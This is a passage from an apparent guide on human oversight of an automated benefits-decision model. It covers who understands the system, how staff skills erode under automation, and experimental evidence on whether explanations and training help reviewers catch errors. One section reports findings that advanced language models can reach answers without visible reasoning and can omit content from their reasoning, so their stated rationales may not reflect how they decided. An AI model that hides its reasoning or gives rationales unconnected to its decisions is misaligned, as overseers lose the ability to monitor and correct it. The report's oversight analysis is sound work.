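In *Three Essays on the Relationship Between Technological Tools and Knowledge Work*, Anthony (2018) points out that complex tools contain assumptions that workers used to make themselves, and proposes a theoretical model in which status within a group helps determine whether workers try to understand those assumptions or accept them. The same work includes a two-year study of an investment bank, which compares how different groups checked their tools' results when they had neither a theory nor a physical test to check them against.

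Caseworkers in the benefits office have a similar difficulty, since a wrong "refuse" looks the same as a right one. A junior caseworker who doubts the label may therefore have little evidence to offer a senior colleague who trusts it.

The accountable person was clearly mistaken in the police case. The other evidence is mostly about the people who built or used the system, but it gives little reason to assume that their managers were better informed. Programmers can decide a legal question without noticing, analysts can defend methods they doubt, and sales staff can pretend to comply. A manager would have to ask quite specific questions to discover any of this.

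### Mapping who can answer which question

Job titles are a poor guide to who understands a system. By title, the data scientists were the experts on CAS, but they did not know that the station had largely stopped using it. An organisation can learn more by listing the questions it may have to answer about a system and finding out who can answer them.

The list should be short, and the organisation can leave out any question whose answer would not change what anyone does or tells a claimant. Geirbo and Røste advise teams to distinguish between what people need to understand and what they do not. One NAV product manager compared the system to a telephone, which people can use without knowing what is inside.

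The benefits office could make such a map in four steps:

1. Collect questions from past complaints, appeals and audits, and add any that the head of service would struggle to answer in court.
2. Put each question separately to the provider, the manager who bought the model, several caseworkers and the head of service. Write down "I don't know" and "ask somebody else" as answers.
3. Ask for evidence, such as a test result, a document or a demonstration on a real claim.
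4. Take 20 recent decisions and trace each one back from the claimant's letter to the model's original output, noting everyone who summarised, edited or replaced it on the way.

The last step would have exposed the substitution at the Dutch police station within a day or two, provided the police had kept the original predictions. The second step is there to catch false beliefs, which people report with as much confidence as true ones. The office might find something like this:

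| Question | Who needs the answer | What the office finds |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict? | Head of service, caseworkers | The head of service says "who is eligible", but the provider says "what caseworkers decided in the past" |
| Who chose the score at which the label changes to "refuse"? | Head of service | An engineer at the provider chose it, and nobody at the office approved it |
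| How does the model treat people who have never had a job? | Head of service, caseworkers | The engineer knows what the model does and the office's lawyer knows what the law requires, but they have never spoken |
| How often is "refuse" wrong for self-employed claimants? | Head of service | Nobody has measured it |
| Why did the model refuse this claim? | Caseworker, if the label influenced the decision | The provider can name the main factors, but takes two weeks |
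| What do caseworkers do when a label puzzles them? | Head of service | Most ask the same senior colleague, who keeps a private list of labels to ignore |

The office should first correct the head of service's mistake about what the model predicts, because the mistake makes a high accuracy figure look more reassuring than it is. Correcting it takes one conversation, but the head of service would not have known to ask for it.

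The engineer and the lawyer need to meet, preferably to go through a few real claims together. The office also has to measure the missing error rate by having someone carefully check a sample of claims. The score for "refuse" is a policy decision, so the head of service should make it and record the reasons. The office needs to address the two-week wait for an explanation through its contract with the provider. Until the provider can answer faster, caseworkers should not refuse a claim based on the label alone.

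The senior colleague is an unofficial knowledge broker, and the private list may be the office's best record of the model's failings. It may also contain prejudices, or faults that the provider fixed long ago. Banning the list would probably just make caseworkers more discreet. The office should instead compare it with a sample of files, report confirmed faults to the provider and show the head of service which labels caseworkers have been ignoring.

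A second caseworker should learn to maintain the list, because otherwise its owner may take it with them when they leave. Anthony found that departures changed how one group of workers used its technology. The office will probably remember to update the map when the provider retrains the model or the benefit rules change. A resignation is easier to overlook, so the exit interviewer could ask the person leaving what colleagues usually ask them about the model.

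## How the required competences change when a system is introduced

An organisation can lose knowledge even when nobody leaves, because people forget skills they no longer use. Staff who check a system's outputs still need many of the skills they used when they made the decisions themselves, but they practise them less. They also have to learn new ones, such as interpreting a score. An office that introduces a system should identify the skills its staff will still need but will stop practising.

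### Why people who monitor a machine need the old skills

This problem arose in factories and aircraft long before it arose in benefits offices. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who usually have to monitor the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual because the plant is already behaving strangely, but the operator may have only watched it for months. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who once ran the plant smoothly may handle it like a beginner.

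Mental skills also fade, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that they would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

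Even watching a system is difficult. In experiments that Bainbridge cites, highly motivated people could not keep looking out for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If managers installed a computer because its judgement was better than the operators', it is also unclear how the operators can tell which of its decisions to accept.

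These difficulties grow over time. The first people to monitor an automated plant had previously run it themselves, and Bainbridge worried that their successors would not have the same skills. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they get the least practice.

A benefits office has some advantages over a chemical plant. Its caseworkers see every claim, and can spend an hour on a puzzling one or ask a colleague. But no alarm alerts them to a wrong "refuse", whereas a fault in a plant often sets one off.

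### From first-hand knowledge to data on a screen

*In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), by the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, describes the change in skills in more detail, drawing partly on research in pulp and paper mills that were moving to computer control. Workers there had relied on "action-centred" skills, which they learned on the job and which depended on sight, touch and smell. In the control room they needed "intellective" skills to work out from figures on a screen what was happening in the mill. A caseworker uses something like an action-centred skill to notice that a claimant hesitates over a question about rent, but needs an intellective skill to understand what a score of 14 out of 20 means.

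Caseworkers can lose discretion as well as practice. In 2002, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis wrote that government was moving away from "street-level" officials, who meet the public and use their own judgement. According to *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022), Bovens and Zouridis argued that in "system-level" bureaucracies discretion passes to the people who program the software. In 2020, Zouridis, Bovens and a colleague went further and suggested that automation could end discretion in individual decisions.

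If discretion moves, whoever takes it on needs the skills to use it well. Programmers need some legal judgement, as they did at NAV, and caseworkers need to recognise when a rule in the software does not suit the person in front of them.

### Automated benefits in Sweden

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the payment of last resort for people who cannot support themselves. Residents have been able to apply online since 2015. In 2017 the municipality added software that imitates a caseworker's computer work. A manager told Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen that the municipality had filmed a caseworker at work and programmed the software from the film. The software logs into the case system, copies the applicant's details, helps check them against other agencies' records and calculates the payment. By 2019, according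 to municipal reports, the software handled 85% of online applications at least in part and 30% entirely.

Caseworkers stopped doing much of their copying, calculating and document checking. Applicants had previously sent in papers such as bank statements. An earlier paper by Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making*, describes how the municipality decided to trust applicants and normally check one application in ten. In 2019 the municipality began requiring some documents again with new applications.

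The municipality found refusals harder to automate. There can be many reasons for a refusal, and the office has to justify each one, so caseworkers kept the complicated refusals and the appeals. Bainbridge described this pattern, in which software does the easy work and people do the rest. The remaining work may also become harder, because caseworkers who rarely see ordinary claims have less to compare unusual ones with.

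New work also appeared. Trelleborg moved applications from social services to its Labour Market Agency. Caseworkers there meet each applicant, often the next day, to check that they are looking for work and make a plan for finding it. Help desk staff explain refusals and how to appeal. Other staff help develop the software and the explanations it sends to applicants.

Staff had mixed feelings about this. A manager recalled caseworkers asking what their new role was and whether they would still work directly with applicants. One caseworker liked concentrating on the law without having to face disappointed, angry or threatening people. The same manager told a conference in 2017 that the administration should not lose "all knowledge about the decision process".

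Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen interviewed only a few people, mostly managers and politicians, and did not investigate whether the decisions were fair. Their work is good evidence of how tasks changed in Trelleborg, but it cannot show whether staff became better or worse at them, or fully separate the effect of the software from that of moving the work to another department.

How managers use the time a system saves also affects which skills staff need. In 2021 researchers interviewed 17 managers and staff in two unnamed Swedish municipalities. In one, caseworkers processed applications and seldom met applicants, while job coaches talked to them. A caseworker there said that each caseworker handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 elsewhere. In the other municipality, managers wanted caseworkers to spend 30% of their time with clients. Similar projects had therefore made skill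 with people less important for caseworkers in the first municipality and more important in the second.

The second municipality had not prepared its caseworkers well for this. They complained that managers had set a target for meetings without explaining what the meetings were for. They also said they saved time mostly by no longer routinely asking for documents, a change that did not require the software.

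### What Danish caseworkers and managers lacked

In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied automation in four areas of Danish government: illness benefits, a scheme to help people return to work after long illnesses, farm subsidies and property valuation. They conducted 60 interviews in 2019 and 2020 and watched caseworkers use the software. In every area except the return-to-work scheme, software made 70% to 80% of the decisions by itself.

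Roehl and Crompvoets distinguish "algorithmic expertise", the ability to operate and understand a decision system, from "material expertise", knowledge of the world of the people it decides about. Caseworkers spent their days in front of screens and needed algorithmic expertise, which sometimes came at the expense of material expertise. Those who handled farm subsidies tended not to understand farming, and some who handled illness benefits did not fully understand the software. Roehl and Crompvoets found no systematic efforts to maintain staff's material expertise.

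Individual caseworkers sometimes made up for this unofficially. One experienced caseworker knew that the automatic messages could seem cold to vulnerable people who had been out of work for a long time, so she often explained beforehand what a message would mean. She thought some of her colleagues did the same, but they did not really discuss it with each other or their manager, so an office could easily lose a skill like this without realizing it.

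Managers also lacked skills they needed. The software gave them plenty of figures on how many cases came in and how many each caseworker completed, but they struggled to judge whether the decisions were good. One head of department wondered whether managers were supposed to judge this when software made most of the decisions. IT departments and suppliers did not seem to help them much.

Someone also has to notice when data from elsewhere changes. The Danish tax authorities sometimes changed how they categorised salaries without clear warning, so missing or faulty salary data reached the illness benefits system, which could then make wrong decisions. A caseworker who knows roughly what a claimant earns is more likely to catch such an error than one who only knows how to use the software. The farm subsidies agency tried to handle such changes by putting lawyers, IT staff and experts on the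 decision process in the same teams. It still had difficulties, but Roehl and Crompvoets consider this the only serious attempt among the organisations they studied.

### Doctors who lose their AI assistant

The Swedish and Danish studies describe changes in work but do not measure skill. The best-known attempt to measure it comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

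*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from roughly the three months afterwards, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

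The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They are very unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, particularly as they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the system made them less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. If they are right, the problem is more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, and more practice might not fix it.

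The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still lower than their unaided rate before the system arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. But the study was not randomised and has no data on how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

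In a later trial in Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and in 27.2% after they stopped using it.

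This result is reassuring but not conclusive. Given the trial's margin of error, the true rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are probably the easiest to miss. The Norwegian doctors went without the system for months, rather than having it only on some days, so they may have got used to relying on themselves again.

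Other direct evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review covering both studies, calls the evidence on colonoscopy inconsistent. An office that wants to know whether its caseworkers are losing skill will have to measure their skill.

### People who never learned to work without the system

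New staff may never acquire the skills that their older colleagues are in danger of losing. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after they gave it up. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was not clearly higher than the first, so there is little sign that the doctors learned anything from using AI. Some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, however, so a modest lasting benefit is possible. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later on, but the study included only six.

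Technology can also stop trainees from practising. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how this happened to trainee surgeons in American teaching hospitals. In a conventional operation, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees take part. A surgical robot lets one surgeon do nearly everything from a console, so most trainees ended up watching. A few became skilled anyway by practising on simulators, studying recordings and operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

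Software in a benefits office could deprive trainee caseworkers of practice much as surgical robots deprive trainee surgeons of it, although the robots do not recommend decisions. New caseworkers usually start with simple claims. If software takes those over, as it did in Trelleborg, they have to start with the difficult ones.

### What changes for the caseworker and the head of service

The benefits office can find out what it stands to lose by listing what each person does before and after the model arrives. A competence is "lost" if the job no longer involves it and "kept" if ordinary work still exercises it. It is "harder to keep" if the person still needs it but gets less practice or less of the information it depends on. For the caseworker, the list might look like this:

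| Competence | Before the model | With the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up income and savings | By hand, on every claim | The software does it | Lost |
| Deciding a claim from the file alone | On every claim | Only when the label seems doubtful | Harder to keep |
| Spotting forged or contradictory documents | While reading every file | Easy to neglect when the label is "pay" | Harder to keep |
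| Finding the reasons for a refusal | Before deciding | Often after seeing the label, so the reasons may be chosen to fit it | Harder to keep |
| Talking to claimants about their circumstances | When the file is unclear | The same, unless the office cuts interviews | Kept |
| Knowing which facts the model never receives | Not needed | On every claim | New |
| Overriding a label and recording why | Not needed | Whenever the file contradicts the label | New |

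The head of service never decided many claims, so the changes are mostly in how they judge other people's work:

| Competence | Before the model | With the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing out claims among caseworkers | By hand, every week | The software does it | Lost |
| Judging a caseworker's decisions | By reading a sample of files | The same, but careless decisions look sound when they match a correct label | Harder to keep |
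| Deciding how much risk of a wrong payment to accept | In written guidance | Partly in the score at which the label changes to "refuse", which the provider may have chosen | Harder to keep |
| Knowing how claimants' lives are changing | From caseworkers' conversations | Less often, if caseworkers spend more time on screens | Harder to keep |
| Explaining benefit policy to auditors and courts | Regularly | Regularly | Kept |
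| Interpreting error rates by group | Seldom needed | Every time new figures arrive | New |
| Questioning the provider about changes to the model | Not needed | At every update | New |
| Suspending the model and running the office without it | Not needed | Rarely, but at short notice | New |

The entries depend on how the office organises the work. If it let the model pay simple claims without review, caseworkers would get even less practice at deciding from the file. The office should fill in the tables together with its caseworkers, because a habit like the Danish caseworker's of preparing people for an automatic message would probably be missing from a job description.

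### Which skills to practise without the model

Staff do not need to practise everything that the model does for them. For each competence that is lost or harder to keep, the office can ask three questions:

1. Would anyone need this skill if the model were wrong or unavailable?
2. Does ordinary work now give people too little practice at it?
3. Would it be too late to look up the method or ask an expert when the need arose?

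Staff should practise a task without the model if the answer to all three questions is yes. For adding up income, the answer to the third is no, since anyone can use a spreadsheet. All three answers are yes for deciding a claim from the file, and a caseworker who has lost that skill may not realise that a label is wrong, and so would not know to ask for help.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If the benefits office already hides the label on a tenth of claims to measure its influence, those claims will provide similar practice. Otherwise it could hide the label on 5% of claims, or 500 a year. With five caseworkers, each would decide about two claims a week unaided. If each of these claims took 20 minutes longer than other claims, the office would spend about 167 extra hours a year on them. Switching the model off for one day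 a month would give caseworkers nearly as much practice, and the head of service would also learn whether the office can cope without it.

Caseworkers will learn little from this unless they find out when they are wrong. The model's hidden label is a poor way to check their decisions because it may be wrong itself. A second caseworker could independently decide some of the same claims, and the two could then review the file together and discuss any differences.

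Deciding claims without the label gives caseworkers too little practice with rare problems. If one claim in 200 contains a forged document, a caseworker who decides 100 claims a year without the label will see a forgery among them only about once every two years. The office can collect old files with known forgeries and use them as exercises, much as Bainbridge recommended simulators for events that operators seldom see. Some exercises should contain unfamiliar kinds of forgery, since caseworkers who have memorised five kinds may miss a sixth.

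The head of service should also decide a few claims from the file each month, without seeing the label or the caseworker's decision. Otherwise they may gradually lose the ability to tell a good decision from one that merely agrees with the model. New caseworkers should spend their first months deciding claims, including many simple ones, without labels. They will be slower at first, but in ten years they may be the only people in the office who can decide a claim without a label.

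The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days and still found fewer adenomas, which is a reason not to rely on practice alone. The office should test its caseworkers on a set of carefully checked old claims before the model arrives and again every year, using different claims of similar difficulty. If it waits until the model is in use, it will have no earlier results to compare with.

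## Whether explanations and training prepare the person

When reviewers do not understand how a system decides, organisations usually give them explanations of its outputs, a training course, or both. In most experiments, explanations did not help people catch the system's errors, and some made people more willing to accept whatever it produced. There is less evidence about training. Having people decide a case before they see the output is the best-supported method and also the most expensive.

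In most of these experiments, researchers recruited members of the public online and paid them a few dollars each. Caseworkers know their subject better and are accountable for the result, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in the benefits office.

### What the caseworker would see

If the model marks a claim "refuse", the provider could add any of four kinds of explanation to the caseworker's screen.

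| Explanation | What the caseworker might see | What it could help with | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Savings +6, irregular income +4, long work record −2" | Finding wrong data, or a fact that counts too heavily | Facts the model never receives |
| A similar case | A past claim with nearly the same figures, which the office refused | Comparing two people's circumstances | Whether the past decision was right |
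| A confidence score | "Refuse, 71%" | Choosing which claims to read closely | Any reason for the label |
| A written rationale | "The bank statements show regular payments that the claimant did not declare" | Knowing which document to open | Whether the label depended on this reason |

A confidence score is useful only if it matches the model's accuracy, so that about 71% of the labels with a score of 71% are correct. Providers often have to adjust the raw scores to achieve this. The head of service should ask whether the providers have done so, and whose claims they used to check the scores.

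### Explaining a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested five ways of presenting a model's estimate. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,156 estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each person read 40 short profiles. Some worked without the model's estimate, and others saw it in one of the five formats, including one that listed the facts that had raised or lowered it.

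Green and Chen scored each format on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of people working alone and 1 is the accuracy of the model. People who saw only the estimate scored 0.46 for defendants and 0.68 for borrowers. Adding the list of facts made no significant difference. No format reached 1, so on average people would have been more accurate if they had always copied the model's estimate.

Participants also could not judge their own accuracy or the model's. Explanations should lead people to rely more on a model when its estimates are better. Participants who saw explanations did so with the loan model, but they relied more on the defendant model when its estimates were worse.

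### Seeing the weights and missing the error

Rudin expected people who could read a model to notice what it left out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple regression model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as \$350,000 for each bathroom.

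The weight the model gave to bathrooms made it badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, so anyone looking at its weights could tell that it ignored bedrooms. People who saw the weights of this version were better at predicting the model's prices, but not at noticing when those prices were wrong.

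Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. Seeing the weights no longer did any clear harm when a message on the screen pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, or in an experiment where people estimated every price before they encountered the model.

The weights still helped the researchers work out which apartments the model would overprice. At the benefits office, whoever tests the model could likewise study its weights to find claims it is likely to get wrong, and caseworkers would see a short warning on those claims, such as "two payslips in one month: check the income". Rudin's case for readable models therefore seems stronger for the people who test a model than for those who review its outputs one by one.

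### Confidence scores, highlights and written arguments

People working with a system can sometimes do better than either would alone, and they may not need an explanation to do so. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 participants. The AI systems were about as accurate as people working alone, so each had a real chance to correct the other's mistakes.

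On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer with a confidence score were right 89% of the time. With the words behind the answer highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. On the logic questions, people did no better with written arguments that a person had prepared from a textbook than with a confidence score.

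On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and misled them when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people found those mistakes easy to spot.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they were no more accurate overall. A caseworker who has started to doubt a label still has to work out the right decision.

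There is less evidence on explanations that show people similar cases. Bansal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which quiz players saw the training examples that had most influenced an AI's answer. The players improved, but the AI alone apparently did better than they did.

### What professional experience adds

Radiologists' training and experience give them some protection against wrong suggestions. In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

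Experience more than doubled the radiologists' chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The experiment did not test explanations. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust, which is a reason to be wary of a provider that introduces its system to caseworkers with a series of examples it gets right.

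### What a 2026 experiment changes

Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any output, so the older results might no longer hold. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people, who each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation.

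Explanations raised the participants' accuracy by about three percentage points, a better result than Green and Chen or Bansal and colleagues found. But the improvement came from people accepting more correct advice. The false override rate (the share of correct outputs that people override) fell from 30.1% to 25.4%. The detection rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

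So the explanations helped, but not with catching wrong advice, which is usually why an organisation appoints a reviewer. Written explanations might benefit an office whose caseworkers override too many correct labels, but there is little reason to expect them to help caseworkers catch more wrong refusals. Even with every kind of help on the screen, participants were right only 67% of the time, so they too would have done better to accept all the advice.

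Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two extra assessments, one that GPT-5.1 made from the photographs alone and one from the car's specifications. This reduced the detection rate from 41.9% to 35.8%. People became more willing to follow the advice when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had made agreement unrelated to whether the advice was right. Agreement may well be informative outside an experiment, but an office that asks a model the same question twice, or buys a second model that learned from the same past decisions, should measure how often both are wrong together before it tells caseworkers that agreement is reassuring.

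The 2026 results mostly fit the earlier ones. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it more. They also cite one encouraging exception, in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A caseworker can check a language model's rationale against the file but cannot check whether the model's decision depended on that rationale. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing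 out any steps. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

A model that can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning can also give a rationale that did not affect the answer. AISI's tests do not show how often this happens in benefit decisions.

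The caseworker can still use the rationale as a list of claims to check. Research that Mishra and colleagues review suggests that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. The office could therefore require every reason to cite a page in the claimant's file. If the rationale mentions undeclared payments, the caseworker opens the bank statements and may find that the claimant's sister was repaying a loan, in which case the reason is wrong whatever role it played in the model's computation.

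This does not protect against omissions. A rationale for "pay" that never mentions the payslips will not prompt anyone to check whether they are forged. Caseworkers should therefore also look at the documents the rationale does not cite, which uses up some of the time the rationale saves.

### Four ways to train reviewers

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, describes two broad approaches researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance on AI. One is to improve people's understanding of the system and its reliability, and the other is to get them to consider the evidence for themselves. General AI literacy courses take the first approach, and having people decide before they see the AI's output is a clear example of the second.

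The costs below are rough estimates for the benefits office's five caseworkers. They assume, as before, that deciding a claim without the label takes an extra 20 minutes.

| Method | What caseworkers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy course | Learn what a model is, what a score means and what automation bias is | 15 hours for one three-hour course |
| Practice on known errors | Decide 20 old claims, some with wrong labels, then see what they missed | 50 hours at half an hour a claim, plus about 40 to establish the right answers |
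| Feedback on their own decisions | Each discuss ten decisions a month that a colleague has checked | 200 hours a year for the checking |
| Deciding first | Record a decision before the label appears | 3,300 hours a year for all 10,000 claims, or 270 for the 800 self-employed ones |

The experiments offer only indirect evidence on general AI literacy courses, and it is discouraging. Green and Chen excluded people who failed a test of whether they had understood the instructions, as did Mishra and colleagues. The remaining participants knew what the advice was and still struggled to tell when it was wrong. A real course would cover more than those instructions, but three hours of training did not stop caseworkers in Douglas County from attributing high scores to criminal records that the tool never used.

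A course is still worth 15 hours if it teaches this particular model's inputs and known failures. It should also cover how much a high score ought to count, which is a policy question. Green and Chen warn in a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), that if public servants behave as the study's participants did, showing them risk scores could shift public policy in unexpected and unjust ways without any democratic debate.

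**Practice on known errors.** None of these experiments tested such a course, but the apartment study suggests that ordinary practice is not enough. Participants in its first experiment practised on ten typical apartments and learned the real price of each, then failed to correct the model's price for the unusual one. The warning about unusual apartments worked better. The office should therefore include practice claims for each known way the model fails, such as a recent change in the savings limit, and tell caseworkers the warning signs afterwards. Most of the labels should be correct, or caseworkers will learn to override everything.

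**Feedback on their own decisions.** Feedback gave the worst results of the four in Green and Chen's experiment, although it seems the most obviously useful. Participants who learned the real outcome after each prediction scored 0.01 for defendants and 0.33 for borrowers, well below those who received only the model's estimate. After the first case, many began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. They had apparently concluded that they should have been certain, although one defendant missing court does not show that an estimate of 30% was wrong.

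This problem may not affect the benefits office as much. A claimant is usually either entitled to the money or not on the day the caseworker decides, so a colleague who checks the file can say whether the decision was right and explain why. The office should give this feedback on accepted labels as well as overrides, because otherwise caseworkers would never hear about the wrong labels they accepted. Half of each caseworker's ten decisions could be accepted labels, preferably on self-employed claims, because checking other claims would seldom reveal a mistake to learn from.

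In Green and Chen's experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing the model's did best. They scored 0.60 for defendants and 0.82 for borrowers, compared with 0.46 and 0.68 for those who saw the model's estimate from the start. Participants in every group showed the racial bias that Green and Chen had found in an earlier experiment, but deciding first led to a 74% smaller racial gap in how they departed from the model's estimates. The lung radiologists who made good use of AI results had also formed their own view first, but so had the breast radiologists who ignored the AI results.

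The people who decided first also seemed to learn from the model, because even their initial estimates were better than those of people who never saw it. In a pilot for the apartment study, people who could see a simple model's weights began to make initial estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions. Caseworkers who learn to estimate as the model does may also repeat its errors in their "independent" decisions, and comparing their decisions with the model's would not reveal those errors. The claims that caseworkers practise on without the label should therefore include some that the model is known to get wrong.

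Staff may not welcome this method. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with language models, notes that measures to make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, even though users rate them less favourably. The office could start with the self-employed claims, where the model is wrong most often. It should not select claims by their label, because caseworkers would soon realise that every claim they had to decide first was labelled "refuse".

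None of these experiments trained anyone in the head of service's position. The head of service needs to notice from a model's figures that it is failing, so a suitable exercise would use old monthly reports, including one in which the overall error rate is good but the rate for one group is bad. The head of service would have to say what to suspend and what else to ask for.

### Signs that only confidence has changed

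Caseworkers' opinion of a course is poor evidence that it worked. On the beer reviews, 70% of Bansal and colleagues' participants who saw explanations prepared by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. The group with explanations was not significantly more accurate. In two of Green and Chen's loan groups, including the one that decided first, the more confident participants did worse.

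A quiz about the model can also mislead an office. The people who saw the simplest apartment model's weights would have done well on such a quiz because they could predict the model's outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, explains that the important ability is telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference, and that measuring it requires looking at people's decisions case by case.

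Suppose the office tests its five caseworkers on 40 old claims before a course and on 40 equally difficult ones afterwards. Ten labels in each set are wrong, so each test produces 50 decisions on wrong labels and 150 on correct ones. The results could look like this:

| Result | Wrong labels overridden, out of 50 | Correct labels overridden, out of 150 | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 20 | 15 | Starting point |
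| After, version A | 30 | 15 | Caseworkers are better at recognising errors |
| After, version B | 30 | 40 | They are more suspicious of every label |
| After, version C | 12 | 5 | They are more trusting of every label |
| After, version D | 20 | 15 | Nothing has changed, even if they feel better prepared |

An office that counts only the errors caseworkers catch could easily mistake version B for a success. In a normal year, the model gives about 9,700 correct labels and 284 wrong ones. At version B's rates, caseworkers would catch about 57 more errors than before the course, but they would also override about 1,600 more correct labels. With version C, total wrong decisions in the test fall from 45 to 43, so an office that looks only at overall accuracy would see a slight improvement even though its caseworkers let through more of the model's errors.

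Ten wrong labels are too few to detect a small improvement, and caseworkers may do better the second time only because they have taken the test before. If possible, the office should train some caseworkers a month later than the others and compare the two groups. With five people, even this comparison will detect only a large effect.

Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green proposes requiring agencies to provide evidence that their planned form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If the training course does not raise the rate at which reviewers detect errors, the head of service should stop using the model on the claims it often gets wrong before paying for another course.

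## Dividing responsibility when no one person understands the system

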